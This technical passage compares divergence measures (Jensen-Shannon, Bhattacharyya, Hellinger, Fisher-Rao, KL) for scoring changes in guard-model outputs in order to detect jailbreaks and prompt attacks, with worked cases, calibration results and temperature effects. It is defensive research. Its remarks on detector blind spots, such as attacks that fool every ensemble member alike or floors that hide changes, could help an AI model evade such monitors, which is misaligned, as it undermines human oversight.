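The same formula measures disagreement in an ensemble, a group of models that each classify the same input. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) equates the JS divergence of the models' predictions with the mutual information between the label and the model. The choice of model takes the place of the coin toss in the earlier example. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this mutual information as how much knowing the model's parameters reduces uncertainty about the label. *DISCO* (2025) states the equivalence for models drawn with equal probability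 and notes that duplicating a model gives it more weight.

An operator with only one classifier can apply the formula to repeated runs of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for image classifiers with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. The entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions measures how much the predictions vary between runs. The paper uses this difference to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from not knowing the right model parameters.

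*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes that interpretation and argues that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. If half the members of a two-label ensemble give "safe" a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, JS is at its maximum of 0.693, although learning the true label would show which half was right. If the members' probabilities for "safe" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this seems to reflect even greater ignorance, but JS is only about 0.193.

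For attack detection, the objection means that a low score is weak evidence of safety. JS is zero when a prompt makes every member equally unsure, and also when an attack fools them all in the same way.

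## Bhattacharyya coefficient and distance

The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) measures how much two output distributions overlap. It takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each label and adds up the results:

BC(P, Q) = Σ √(p_i q_i)

BC is 1 when the distributions are equal and 0 when they have no label in common. The Bhattacharyya distance (BD) turns this similarity into a divergence by taking the logarithm:

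BD(P, Q) = −ln BC(P, Q)

In Case A, where 0.30 of the probability moves from safe to controversial, the three labels contribute √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.735, √(0.05 × 0.35) = 0.132 and √(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.050 to BC. BC is therefore 0.917 and BD is 0.087. In Case B, where the probability of unsafe falls from 0.05 to one in a million, BC is 0.975 and BD is 0.025. BD, like JS, is therefore larger for Case A, whereas KL(P‖Q) is larger for Case B.

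The coefficient is named after Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya, a statistician at the Indian Statistical Institute. Jolad, Roman and colleagues credit it to his papers of 1943 and 1946 in *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012). His 1946 paper, *On a measure of divergence between two multinomial populations*, deals with populations whose members each fall into one of a fixed set of categories, much as a classifier's inputs fall under its labels.

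Kailath (1967) introduced the Bhattacharyya distance (BD), −ln BC, in *The Divergence and Bhattacharyya Distance Measures in Signal Selection* and named it after Bhattacharyya. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bhattacharyya distance*, Bhattacharyya's own 1943 distance is different, so his original paper is the wrong place to look up the formula. Kailath wanted to choose signals that a receiver could easily tell apart. He compared BD with the sum of the KL divergences in both orders and found that BD was often easier to compute and gave results at least as good in the problems he tried.

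### The angle between two outputs

BC is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for P and one for Q, whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. The squared coordinates of each vector are the original probabilities, which sum to one, so each vector has length one. For two vectors of length one, the cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which here is BC.

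No coordinate is negative, so the angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees. The angle is 0 degrees for equal distributions and 90 degrees for distributions with no common label. It is 23.5 degrees in Case A and 12.9 degrees in Case B.

Several other measures are functions of BC:

| Measure | Formula | Range | Obeys triangle inequality | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya distance | −ln BC | 0 to ∞ | No | 0.087 | 0.025 |
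| Hellinger distance | √(1 − BC) | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.288 | 0.158 |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 2 arccos BC | 0 to π | Yes | 0.820 | 0.449 |
| Rényi divergence of order ½ | −2 ln BC | 0 to ∞ | No | 0.173 | 0.051 |

The Hellinger distance is proportional to the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors, but sources scale it differently. The formula √(1 − BC) gives 0.288 for Case A. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) omits a factor of ½ under the square root, which gives 0.407. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses the name "Hellinger distance" for the squared straight-line distance, Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² = 2(1 − BC), which is 0.166.

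The Fisher-Rao distance follows the surface of the sphere instead of cutting through it. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the length of the shortest path between two distributions, where the Fisher information determines the length of each small step. For a distribution over labels, the squared length of a small step is the sum of (change in p_i)²/p_i. Replacing each p_i with z_i = 2√p_i turns this into the ordinary squared length of a step in z. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) explains that the z vectors lie on a sphere of radius 2 because their squared coordinates sum to 4. The shortest path is an arc whose length is the radius times the angle between the two vectors, or 2 arccos BC. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) derives the same formula.

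The Rényi divergences are a family with a parameter α, called the order:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(Σ p_i^α q_i^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the KL divergence. At α = ½, D_α equals −2 ln BC, or twice BD. Van Erven and Harremoës note that ½ is the only value of α at which swapping P and Q never changes D_α. They also prove that D_α never decreases as α increases, so twice BD cannot exceed either KL(P‖Q) or KL(Q‖P). In Case B, twice BD is 0.0509 and the smaller KL value is 0.0514.

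For small changes, all these measures give nearly the same information. Miyamoto and colleagues give KL as roughly half the squared Fisher-Rao distance when the two distributions are close. If P changes to (0.89, 0.06, 0.05), half the squared distance is 0.00097, and KL is 0.00094 in one order and 0.00100 in the other. The approximation fails when any label's probability changes by a large factor. In Case B, half the squared distance is 0.101, but KL is 0.492 in one order and 0.051 in the other.

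### Identical rankings, with one exception

BD, the Hellinger distance, the Fisher-Rao distance and the Rényi divergence of order ½ all rise as BC falls. If each input has one reference distribution, all four therefore rank the inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Only the threshold differs between them. A BD threshold of 0.05 flags the same inputs as a threshold of 0.221 for Hellinger, 0.627 for Fisher-Rao or 0.10 for Rényi.

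Researchers have tested Fisher-Rao and Rényi scores as detectors more than BD, but results for a Fisher-Rao score with one reference also apply to BD because both are functions of BC. Results for Rényi scores apply only at order ½, because other orders are not functions of BC and can rank inputs differently. Jolad and colleagues propose a family of BD variants that never exceed 1, for operators who want a bounded score. These variants are also functions of BC, so they can't detect anything that BD misses.

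*GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) notes that BC, Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance can be converted into one another, but its formula for Fisher-Rao distance has a cosine where it needs an arccosine. As printed, the formula gives a distance of 1.08 between two equal distributions. The correct formula is 2 arccos(1 − H²), where H = √(1 − BC) is the Hellinger distance, and it gives zero for equal distributions.

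The rankings can differ when a detector adds up distances to several references. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) does this to detect inputs unlike a classifier's training data. It computes a typical output for each label, then adds up the Fisher-Rao distances from a new output to each typical output.

Suppose a two-label classifier has the stored averages (0.99, 0.01) for safe prompts and (0.01, 0.99) for unsafe ones. One new prompt gets the output (0.99, 0.01) and another gets (0.50, 0.50):

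| Sum of distances to both averages | Output (0.99, 0.01) | Output (0.50, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| BD | 1.614 | 0.512 |
| Hellinger | 0.895 | 0.950 |
| Fisher-Rao | 2.741 | 2.741 |

Summed BD ranks the confident output as more unusual than the undecided one, summed Hellinger distance reverses that order, and summed Fisher-Rao distance ranks them equally. BD has no upper limit, so the one large distance from the confident output to the unsafe average dominates its sum. Hellinger distance flattens out near 1, so two moderate distances add up to more than one large one.

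The tie occurs because, with two labels, every output lies on a single arc. Between the two averages, moving towards one means moving away from the other by the same amount, so every output there gets the same total. This makes the summed Fisher-Rao score useless for a guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Gomes and colleagues tested image classifiers with 10 or 100 labels, whose outputs are not confined to one arc.

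Using the smallest distance instead of the sum avoids the disagreement, because the nearest reference is the same for all four measures. Averaging over several altered copies of a prompt has the same problem as summing. An operator who averages should test BD and Hellinger as separate detectors.

### Infinite values and gradual changes

BD is symmetric, and it is infinite only when no label has nonzero probability under both P and Q. If the Case B reference gave "unsafe" a probability of exactly zero, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, but BD would be 0.026.

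BD also gives a finite value for the one-hot target in Chen and colleagues' jailbreak detector, where one token has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. If the chatbot gives that token a probability of m, BC is √m and BD is −½ ln m, whichever distribution comes first. BD is therefore half the cross-entropy, −ln m.

BD has no upper limit, which helps it separate extreme differences. It is 1.61 between the output (0.99, 0.01) and its mirror image, and 6.21 between (0.999999, 0.000001) and its mirror image. For the same two pairs, the Hellinger distance rises only from 0.895 to 0.999. Like JS, it gives extreme cases similar values near its maximum.

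BD is not a distance in the strict sense because it violates the triangle inequality. In the earlier example of gradual change from (0.90, 0.10) through (0.50, 0.50) to (0.10, 0.90), each step has a BD of 0.112, for a total of 0.223, but the BD between the first and last outputs is 0.511.

The square root of JS satisfies the triangle inequality, but the square root of BD does not. The square roots of BD for the two steps add up to 0.668, less than the direct value of 0.715. The Hellinger distance satisfies the inequality, with steps that total 0.650 and a direct distance of 0.632. The Fisher-Rao steps total exactly the direct distance, 1.855, because the output moves in one direction along an arc. Both the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances are better than BD for adding up changes over time.

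### Adding up harm categories

Like KL, and unlike JS and the Hellinger distance, BD adds up over independent questions. The BC for a pair of independent answers is the product of their individual BCs, so the BD, which is the negative logarithm of the BC, is the sum of their individual BDs.

For the film frame from OpenAI's moderation guide and its altered copy, the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.046 for violence and 0.020 for graphic violence, a total of 0.066. If the violence and graphic violence answers were independent, this total would also be the distance between the two images' joint distributions over both answers.

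But if graphic violence always counts as violence, the BD over the three possible outcomes is 0.050, so the sum overstates the change by about 30%, much as it does for KL. Summing BD over OpenAI's 13 categories is justified for the same reason as summing KL, and has the same weakness when categories overlap. BD has the advantage over KL that the order of the arguments doesn't matter and a single zero can't make the total infinite.

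### Guessing which distribution produced a label

BC also limits how well anyone can tell two distributions apart from a single label. In the fair-coin example used to explain JS, the observer's best strategy is to guess whichever distribution gives the label the higher probability. The observer is wrong when the label came from the other one, so the chance of error is

e = ½ Σ min(p_i, q_i)

Jolad and colleagues credit Kailath with bounds on this error in terms of BC:

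(1 − √(1 − BC²)) / 2 ≤ e ≤ BC / 2

The upper bound holds because the smaller of two probabilities is never more than the square root of their product. The lower bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Across all outputs, the smaller of the two probabilities at each output sum to 2e and the larger ones sum to 2 − 2e, so BC² is at most the product of these sums, 4e(1 − e). Solving for e gives the bound.

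In Case A, the smaller probabilities are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, so the true error is half their sum, 0.35. The lower and upper bounds are 0.30 and 0.46. In Case B, the true error is 0.475, barely better than chance, and the bounds are 0.39 and 0.49.

Other bounds on the Bayes error can be tighter than those from BC. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) treats BC/2 as a special case of the Chernoff bound, which replaces the square roots in BC with whatever powers make the bound lowest. In Case A, the best powers lower the upper bound only from 0.459 to 0.458. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure* (Berisha, Wisler and colleagues, 2014) proves that a different divergence, ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)²/(p_i + q_i), always gives bounds at least as tight as those from BC when the two distributions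 are equally likely. In Case A, this divergence gives a lower bound of 0.31 and an upper bound of 0.43.

The exact error is easy to calculate for one draw from three labels, but with many draws the calculation has to cover every possible sequence of labels, so a bound is more useful. The BC for n independent draws is BCⁿ, so the error is at most BCⁿ/2. In Case A, 46 draws are enough to guarantee an error below 1%. Each draw multiplies the upper bound by exp(−BD), so BD is the rate at which the bound shrinks.

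A higher BD does not always mean a lower error. The distributions (0.80, 0.20) and (1, 0) have a BD of 0.112, which is higher than in Case A, but the error in telling them apart is also higher, at 0.40 with equal prior probabilities. The ranking of the errors depends on the priors. If the first distribution in each pair has a prior probability of 0.20, the error is 0.16 for the new pair and 0.20 for Case A. Kailath proved that the pair with the higher BD has the lower error for at least some prior probabilities, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

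These errors apply to an observer who sees one label and has to guess its source. An attack detector has both distributions in full and has to decide whether the difference between them points to an attack, so these errors are not its error rate.

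## How a rare label moves each measure

The KL divergence, JS divergence and Bhattacharyya distance (BD) do not all give the same ranking of the two worked cases by size of change. In the table, P is the output for the prompt under test, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and Q is the reference. The last row gives T, the amount of probability that has moved, which is usually called the total variation.

| | Case A | Case B |
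|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.268 | 0.492 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.438 | 0.051 |
| JS | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| BD | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Only KL(P‖Q) ranks Case B above Case A. Which ranking is better depends on whether the loss of a rare label is a sign of an attack or an artifact of the classifier.

### A label that falls towards zero

In KL(P‖Q), a label contributes p ln(p/q). If p stays fixed, each tenfold drop in q increases the contribution by p ln 10, or about 2.3p, without limit. For p = 0.05, each tenfold drop adds 0.115 nats.

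The next table shows the effect on each measure when "unsafe" falls from 0.05 in P to q in the reference and "safe" gains what it loses, so that the reference is (0.95 − q, 0.05, q):

| q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 0.0079 |
| 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.0155 | 0.0189 |
| 0.000001 (Case B) | 0.492 | 0.051 | 0.0177 | 0.0254 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.838 | 0.051 | 0.0177 | 0.0257 |
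| 0 | ∞ | 0.051 | 0.0177 | 0.0257 |

Lowering Q's probability for the rare label from one in a million to one in a billion moves less than a millionth of the total probability, but it raises KL(P‖Q) by 0.346, which is more than its value for Case A.

The other columns level off. In JS, the average of p and q approaches p/2 as q falls, so the label's contribution approaches ½ p ln 2, or 0.347p. For p = 0.05 that is 0.0173, nearly all of the final 0.0177. In the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC), a label contributes p if it is unchanged and nothing if it vanishes, so BC can lose at most 0.05 through this label. The term for "safe" rises from 0.900 to 0.925, which offsets about half the loss and leaves BC at 0.975. BD levels off more slowly than JS because √q shrinks more slowly than q. At q = 0.001, JS has reached 88% of its limit and BD 74%.

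Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, gives a general rule for these limits. An f-divergence is any measure of the form Σ q_i f(p_i/q_i), where f is convex (curves upwards) and f(1) = 0. A label with q = 0 adds p times the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. For KL(P‖Q), f(u) = u ln u, so f(u)/u = ln u and the limit is infinite. For JS the limit is ½ ln 2. BD is not an f-divergence, but 1 − BC is, and its limit is also finite.

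### A label that rises from almost nothing

If the label instead has almost no probability in P and 0.05 in the reference Q, KL(Q‖P) contains the term q ln(q/p), which grows by 2.3q each time p falls by a factor of ten. The corresponding term in KL(P‖Q), p ln(p/q), approaches zero. When p is one in a million, these are the Case B distributions with P and Q swapped, so the two KL values in the table also swap, while JS and BD stay the same.

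KL(P‖Q) still reflects the rise, but only through the labels that lost probability as a result. If those labels keep their proportions to one another, KL(P‖Q) approaches −ln(1 − q), where q is the rare label's new probability. That is 0.051 for a rise to 0.05 and 0.693 for a rise to 0.50. KL(Q‖P) is 6.21 for a rise from one in a million to 0.50.

A label that is rare in both distributions has little effect on any of the measures. If "unsafe" rises from one in a million in P to one in a thousand in Q, at the expense of "safe", KL(Q‖P) is only 0.006.

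### Sign of attack or accident of the classifier

KL(P‖Q) ranks Case B first. This ranking is correct if removing the words that carry an attack usually causes a fall like the one in Case B, and editing innocent prompts rarely does. But if the classifier's smallest probabilities vary by factors of thousands between harmless rewordings, the same ranking produces false alarms.

Very small probabilities from guard models may be unreliable. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether nine guard models were right as often as their probabilities implied. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They consider an error above 10% poor, and the lowest average error on prompts was WildGuard's 14.4%.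 On one set of prompts, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

These results don't test small probabilities directly. With bins a tenth wide, a prompt the classifier rates "safe" with probability 0.95 falls in the same bin as one it rates "safe" with probability 0.999999. Checking whether a probability of one in a million is accurate would take many millions of labelled prompts. A detector only needs the probabilities to change more for attacks than for benign inputs, and they could do so even if the model is badly calibrated. The operator has to compare the two groups to find out whether they do.

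Researchers who compare the next-token distributions of language models have mostly worried that rare tokens will inflate the score without reflecting a meaningful difference. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), which measures how much a model's answer depends on each part of its source text, argues that KL and the sum of KL in both directions overweight rare tokens, so a few positions where the second distribution has a tiny probability can dominate the score for a whole sentence. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's next-token distribution when the prompt reveals the user's identity with the distribution for a neutral prompt. It uses JS because JS is symmetric, bounded and stable when the distributions barely overlap. In the high-scoring samples that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens from vocabularies of 33,000 to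 152,000 accounted for over 90% of JS, and these were words associated with the identity rather than filler.

The case against KL is weaker for a safety classifier than for a language model, whose vocabulary has thousands of rare tokens that are irrelevant to the question. A three-label classifier has at most two rare labels, and one of them is often "unsafe".

### When the change is small

The choice between the measures hardly matters when every label's probability changes by a small fraction of itself. Write q = p + d for each label, where the changes d sum to zero. Then

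p ln(p/q) = −p ln(1 + d/p) ≈ −d + d²/(2p)

The −d terms cancel in the sum, so KL(P‖Q) is about half of

χ² = Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i

which is the chi-square divergence. For JS, the average M lies halfway between P and Q, so each change is half as large and its square a quarter as large. Both KL terms in JS are therefore about χ²/8, and so is their mean. For BC, √(pq) is about p + d/2 − d²/(8p), which sums to 1 − χ²/8, and BD is then about χ²/8 as well.

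For small changes, KL is about four times JS or BD, so all three rank these changes alike. An operator who switches from KL to JS can divide the threshold by four if it is low enough to correspond to a small change. Sason proves that the approximation holds for both KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), because the functions f that define them have the same curvature at the point where P and Q are equal.

If one percentage point moves from "unsafe" to "safe", P = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.91, 0.05, 0.04), and χ² is 0.00211.

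| | Exact | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.001212 | 0.001056 | −13% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.001130 | 0.001056 | −7% |
| JS | 0.000292 | 0.000264 | −10% |
| BD | 0.000292 | 0.000264 | −10% |

The approximation's error depends on how much a label's probability changes relative to its starting value, and "unsafe" lost a fifth of its probability. If one percentage point moves between two labels that start at 0.50 each, the error in KL(P‖Q) is only 0.02%. If a label in a two-label output falls from 0.011 to 0.001, also a change of one percentage point, the exact KL(P‖Q) is 3.6 times the approximation.

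According to an error bound in Sason's paper, if no label's probability changes by more than 20% of its value in P, KL(Q‖P) is within 25% of χ²/2 and KL(P‖Q) is within 56%. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) uses limits on the ratios between the two distributions to derive similar bounds for other f-divergences. χ²/2 can be far from KL even when total variation is small. In Case B, total variation is 0.05, but χ²/2 is 0.026 while KL(P‖Q) is 0.492.

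JS and BD also give extra weight to rare labels, because the common form χ² divides each squared change by p. In the test above, "unsafe" and "safe" both changed by 0.01, but "unsafe" contributed 0.00200 to χ² and "safe" only 0.00011, because "safe" was 18 times as probable. Unlike KL(P‖Q), JS and BD limit this extra weight. Total variation gives rare labels no extra weight.

### What a low divergence guarantees

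Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any label or group of labels, which makes it useful for judging the other measures. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that total variation equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions. In Case A the overlap is 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.70, so total variation is again 0.30.

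Pinsker's inequality limits total variation, T, in terms of KL:

T ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

Since T is the same in both orders, the operator can calculate the limit on T from the smaller KL value. This gives a limit of 0.37 in Case A, where T is 0.30, and 0.16 in Case B, where T is 0.05. If KL is at most 0.02, no label's probability can differ by more than 0.10, so if "safe" has a probability of 0.95 in a prompt's reference distribution, it must have at least 0.85 in the prompt's own distribution.

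The lower bound on JS given earlier also means that T is at most √(2 JS). Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, quote an extension of Pinsker's inequality to Rényi divergences, which at order ½ means that T is at most √(2 BD). These bounds guarantee that T is at most 0.10 if KL is at most 0.02, or if either JS or BD is at most 0.005, so the factor of four appears here too. Both this paper and Sason's later one define total variation as the full sum of the absolute differences, so their values are twice those used here.

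*NeuronGuard* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how far a language model's outputs for unsafe prompts can change when some of its neurons are disabled. If the KL divergence averages at most η over those prompts, the total variation averages at most √(η/2). This bound applies only to the average, so the outputs for a single prompt can change by more.

Pinsker's inequality is useless once KL reaches 2, because its upper bound on total variation (T) is then at least 1, and T never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, T ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), still gives a bound below 1. For the two-label outputs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), KL is 4.50 and T is 0.98. Pinsker's bound is 1.50, and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is 0.994.

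The converse of Pinsker's inequality fails. A high KL divergence doesn't guarantee that much probability has moved, and Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily high. They do give an upper limit that depends on r, the largest ratio p_i/q_i for any label:

KL(P‖Q) ≤ T ln r / (1 − 1/r)

In Case A, r is 1.5 and the upper limit on KL(P‖Q) is 0.365. In Case B, r is 50,000 and the limit is 0.541, close to the actual value of 0.492. If no label could be more than ten times as probable in P as in the reference, a total variation of 0.05 could not produce a KL(P‖Q) above 0.128. Setting a minimum reference probability therefore lowers KL(P‖Q), because it limits this ratio. An operator who logs total variation alongside KL(P‖Q) can also see which high scores come from a rare label.

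### Two labels and a uniform reference

The outputs of a guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" are commonly compared with a uniform reference, (0.50, 0.50). In this comparison, all three measures rank inputs in the same order as confidence, the higher of the two probabilities, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the ranking.

To prove this, let c be the confidence. Swapping the labels changes nothing, because the reference gives both the same probability. Any f-divergence from the uniform distribution is then

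½ f(2c) + ½ f(2 − 2c)

When c rises slightly, the first term changes in proportion to the slope of f at 2c, and the second in proportion to minus the slope at 2 − 2c. For both orders of KL, for JS and for 1 − BC, the slope of f increases as its argument increases. When c is above 0.50, 2c is greater than 2 − 2c, so the slope at 2c is greater and the total rises. BD rises with 1 − BC, so it rises with c too.

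A detector that uses any of these divergences therefore has the same AUROC as one that uses the confidence. Entropy and the margin (the difference between the two probabilities) also give the same AUROC, in entropy's case because KL from the uniform distribution is ln 2 minus the entropy. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024), which uses such scores to choose training examples, notes that confidence, margin and entropy perform identically with two labels.

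*Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates the two-label entropy as ln 2 minus half the squared margin. KL from the uniform distribution is then about half the squared margin, which matches the small-change formula. At a confidence of 0.60, the approximation gives a KL of 0.0200, close to the exact 0.0201. At 0.99, it gives 0.480, well below the exact 0.637.

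With three labels, the equivalence no longer holds. The output (0.50, 0.50, 0) has a lower confidence than (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), but its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is higher, at 0.405 against 0.148. Its BD from uniform is also higher, at 0.203 against 0.037. Both values are higher because the first output gives the third label zero probability, which the highest probability alone doesn't show.

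## Floors, temperature, rounding and missing probabilities

An operator can keep KL(P‖Q) finite when the reference contains zeros by replacing them with a small positive number, called a floor. The size of the floor largely determines the score.

Suppose P is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) as before and the reference Q is (0.95, 0.05, 0). The operator raises the zero to the floor and subtracts the same amount from the "safe" probability. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.148 with a floor of 0.001, 0.492 with 10⁻⁶ (the Case B reference) and 1.183 with 10⁻¹², while JS never exceeds 0.018 and BD never exceeds 0.026.

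A KL threshold is therefore meaningful only if the floor is specified. A threshold of 0.3 flags this change if the floor is below about 0.00005 and misses it otherwise. The floor can also change the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC. For example, Case A scores 0.268 with any of these floors because none of its probabilities falls below them, while Case B scores higher than Case A only if the floor is below about 0.00009.

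The floor also caps KL at minus the floor's natural logarithm, which is 6.9 for a floor of 0.001, 13.8 for 10⁻⁶ and 27.6 for 10⁻¹². If an operator averages KL over several altered copies of a prompt, a very low floor can let one copy dominate the average.

Floors need more care when the distribution covers a whole vocabulary. A floor of 10⁻⁶ on each of 150,000 tokens adds up to 0.15, so the operator has to renormalise the probabilities. Mixing the reference with a small share of the uniform distribution avoids this, because a mixture of two distributions already sums to one. A sensible floor is probably the smallest probability that the classifier reproduces reliably across harmless rewordings of the same prompt.

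### Temperature

Temperature T changes the softmax formula to

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising, so an operator who has only the probabilities can still change the temperature.

Temperature never changes which label is most probable for an input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Chen and colleagues, whose jailbreak detector uses the highest first-token probability, give an example with the logits (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 8). The second has the higher top probability at temperature 1 (0.787 against 0.731), but the first does at temperature 2 (about 0.62 against 0.58).

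The order changes because different logits matter at different temperatures. At a low temperature, the highest probability depends mostly on the closest competitors, and 9 is closer to 10 than 8 is. At a high temperature, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, a gap of 3.3 for the first output and 1.3 for the second. With only two labels, the order can't change, because confidence always rises with the difference between the two logits.

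A higher temperature might seem to be a way of reducing KL's sensitivity to rare labels, but in Case B it increases the score:

| | Case A, T = 1 | Case B, T = 1 | Case A, T = 2 | Case B, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.112 | 0.696 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.438 | 0.051 | 0.133 | 0.169 |
| JS | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| BD | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.075 |

At temperature 2, P becomes (0.680, 0.160, 0.160) and the Case B reference becomes (0.813, 0.186, 0.0008). The log ratio for "unsafe" falls by about half, from 10.8 to 5.3, but its weight in KL(P‖Q) more than triples, from 0.05 to 0.16. KL(P‖Q) for Case B peaks at about 0.71 near temperature 1.75, then falls to 0.55 at temperature 3 and 0.10 at temperature 10.

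At temperature 2, all four scores rank Case B above Case A, not just KL(P‖Q). At high temperatures, both distributions are close to uniform, so the small-change approximation applies and gives

KL(P‖Q) ≈ Var(ln(p_i/q_i)) / (2T²)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities at temperature 1 and Var is the variance across the labels, each counted equally. JS and BD are about a quarter of this. A label's starting probability no longer matters, only the factor by which it changed, and "unsafe" changed by a factor of 50,000. An operator who chose JS to limit the influence of rare labels would lose that protection by raising the temperature.

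Raising the temperature is useful when the classifier is so confident that every divergence is close to zero. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) describes this problem in a detector of manipulated images, which uses JS to compare a classifier's output for an image with its output for a reconstructed copy. When one logit was far above the rest, softmax gave that label a probability close to 1 for both the image and the copy, so JS was very small.

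For example, suppose the difference between two logits falls from 20 to 10. The probability of the less likely label rises from about two in a billion to 0.000045, and the JS between the two outputs is only 0.000016. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 reduces the differences to 2 and 1. The outputs are then (0.88, 0.12) and (0.73, 0.27), and JS is 0.018.

Meng used two JS detectors on the CIFAR-10 images, one at temperature 10 and one at temperature 40. Lower temperatures worked better on attacks that produced a wrong label with low confidence, and higher ones worked better on attacks that produced it with high confidence. This suggests that an operator should test several temperatures. Both distributions in a comparison have to use the same temperature, and a threshold set at one temperature doesn't carry over to another.

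### Overconfident guard models

Guard models often produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, as Liu and colleagues found in 2024. Newer models have the same problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guard models on seven sets of prompts and responses. These are the averages for five of them:

| | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
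| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Negative log-likelihood is the average cross-entropy, the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that always answered (0.50, 0.50) would provide no information and score 0.69. Llama Guard 4 scores 1.69, which is far worse, although its calibration error is ordinary. A few mistakes made with extreme confidence can produce a score this high. If a model gave the correct label a probability of 10⁻⁷ on a tenth of inputs, those inputs alone would add 1.6 to the average.

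Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which had the best average on both measures. It estimates how probable the text is under each label, rather than predicting a label from the text.

Lek and colleagues also ran guard models on the beginnings of prompts, adding a tenth of the text at a time. In many models, the probability of "unsafe" jumped from low to nearly 1 when a short suspicious phrase appeared. An operator who compares successive outputs, or who deletes words from a prompt, should therefore expect some large divergences on harmless text.

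One remedy is to choose the temperature that makes the probabilities match the model's accuracy on labelled examples. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reduced the calibration error of a small guard model for text and images from 4.3% to 1.5% this way. Liu and colleagues had less success when they chose each model's temperature on one set of prompts and applied it to others. The average error on prompts never fell by more than 2.2 percentage points. On responses, it fell for eight of the nine models but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge.

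Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for an empty input, such as a single space, and then renormalises. This helped most models on prompts, but WildGuard's average error rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt with a 1% probability of being unsafe would get 67% after the correction.

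Training guard models to give consistent answers to text with the same meaning can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a 35–40% lower calibration error for the Llama Guard models after this training. However, good calibration doesn't guarantee good attack detection, because a temperature that makes the probabilities accurate on average may still give attacks and benign inputs similar divergences.

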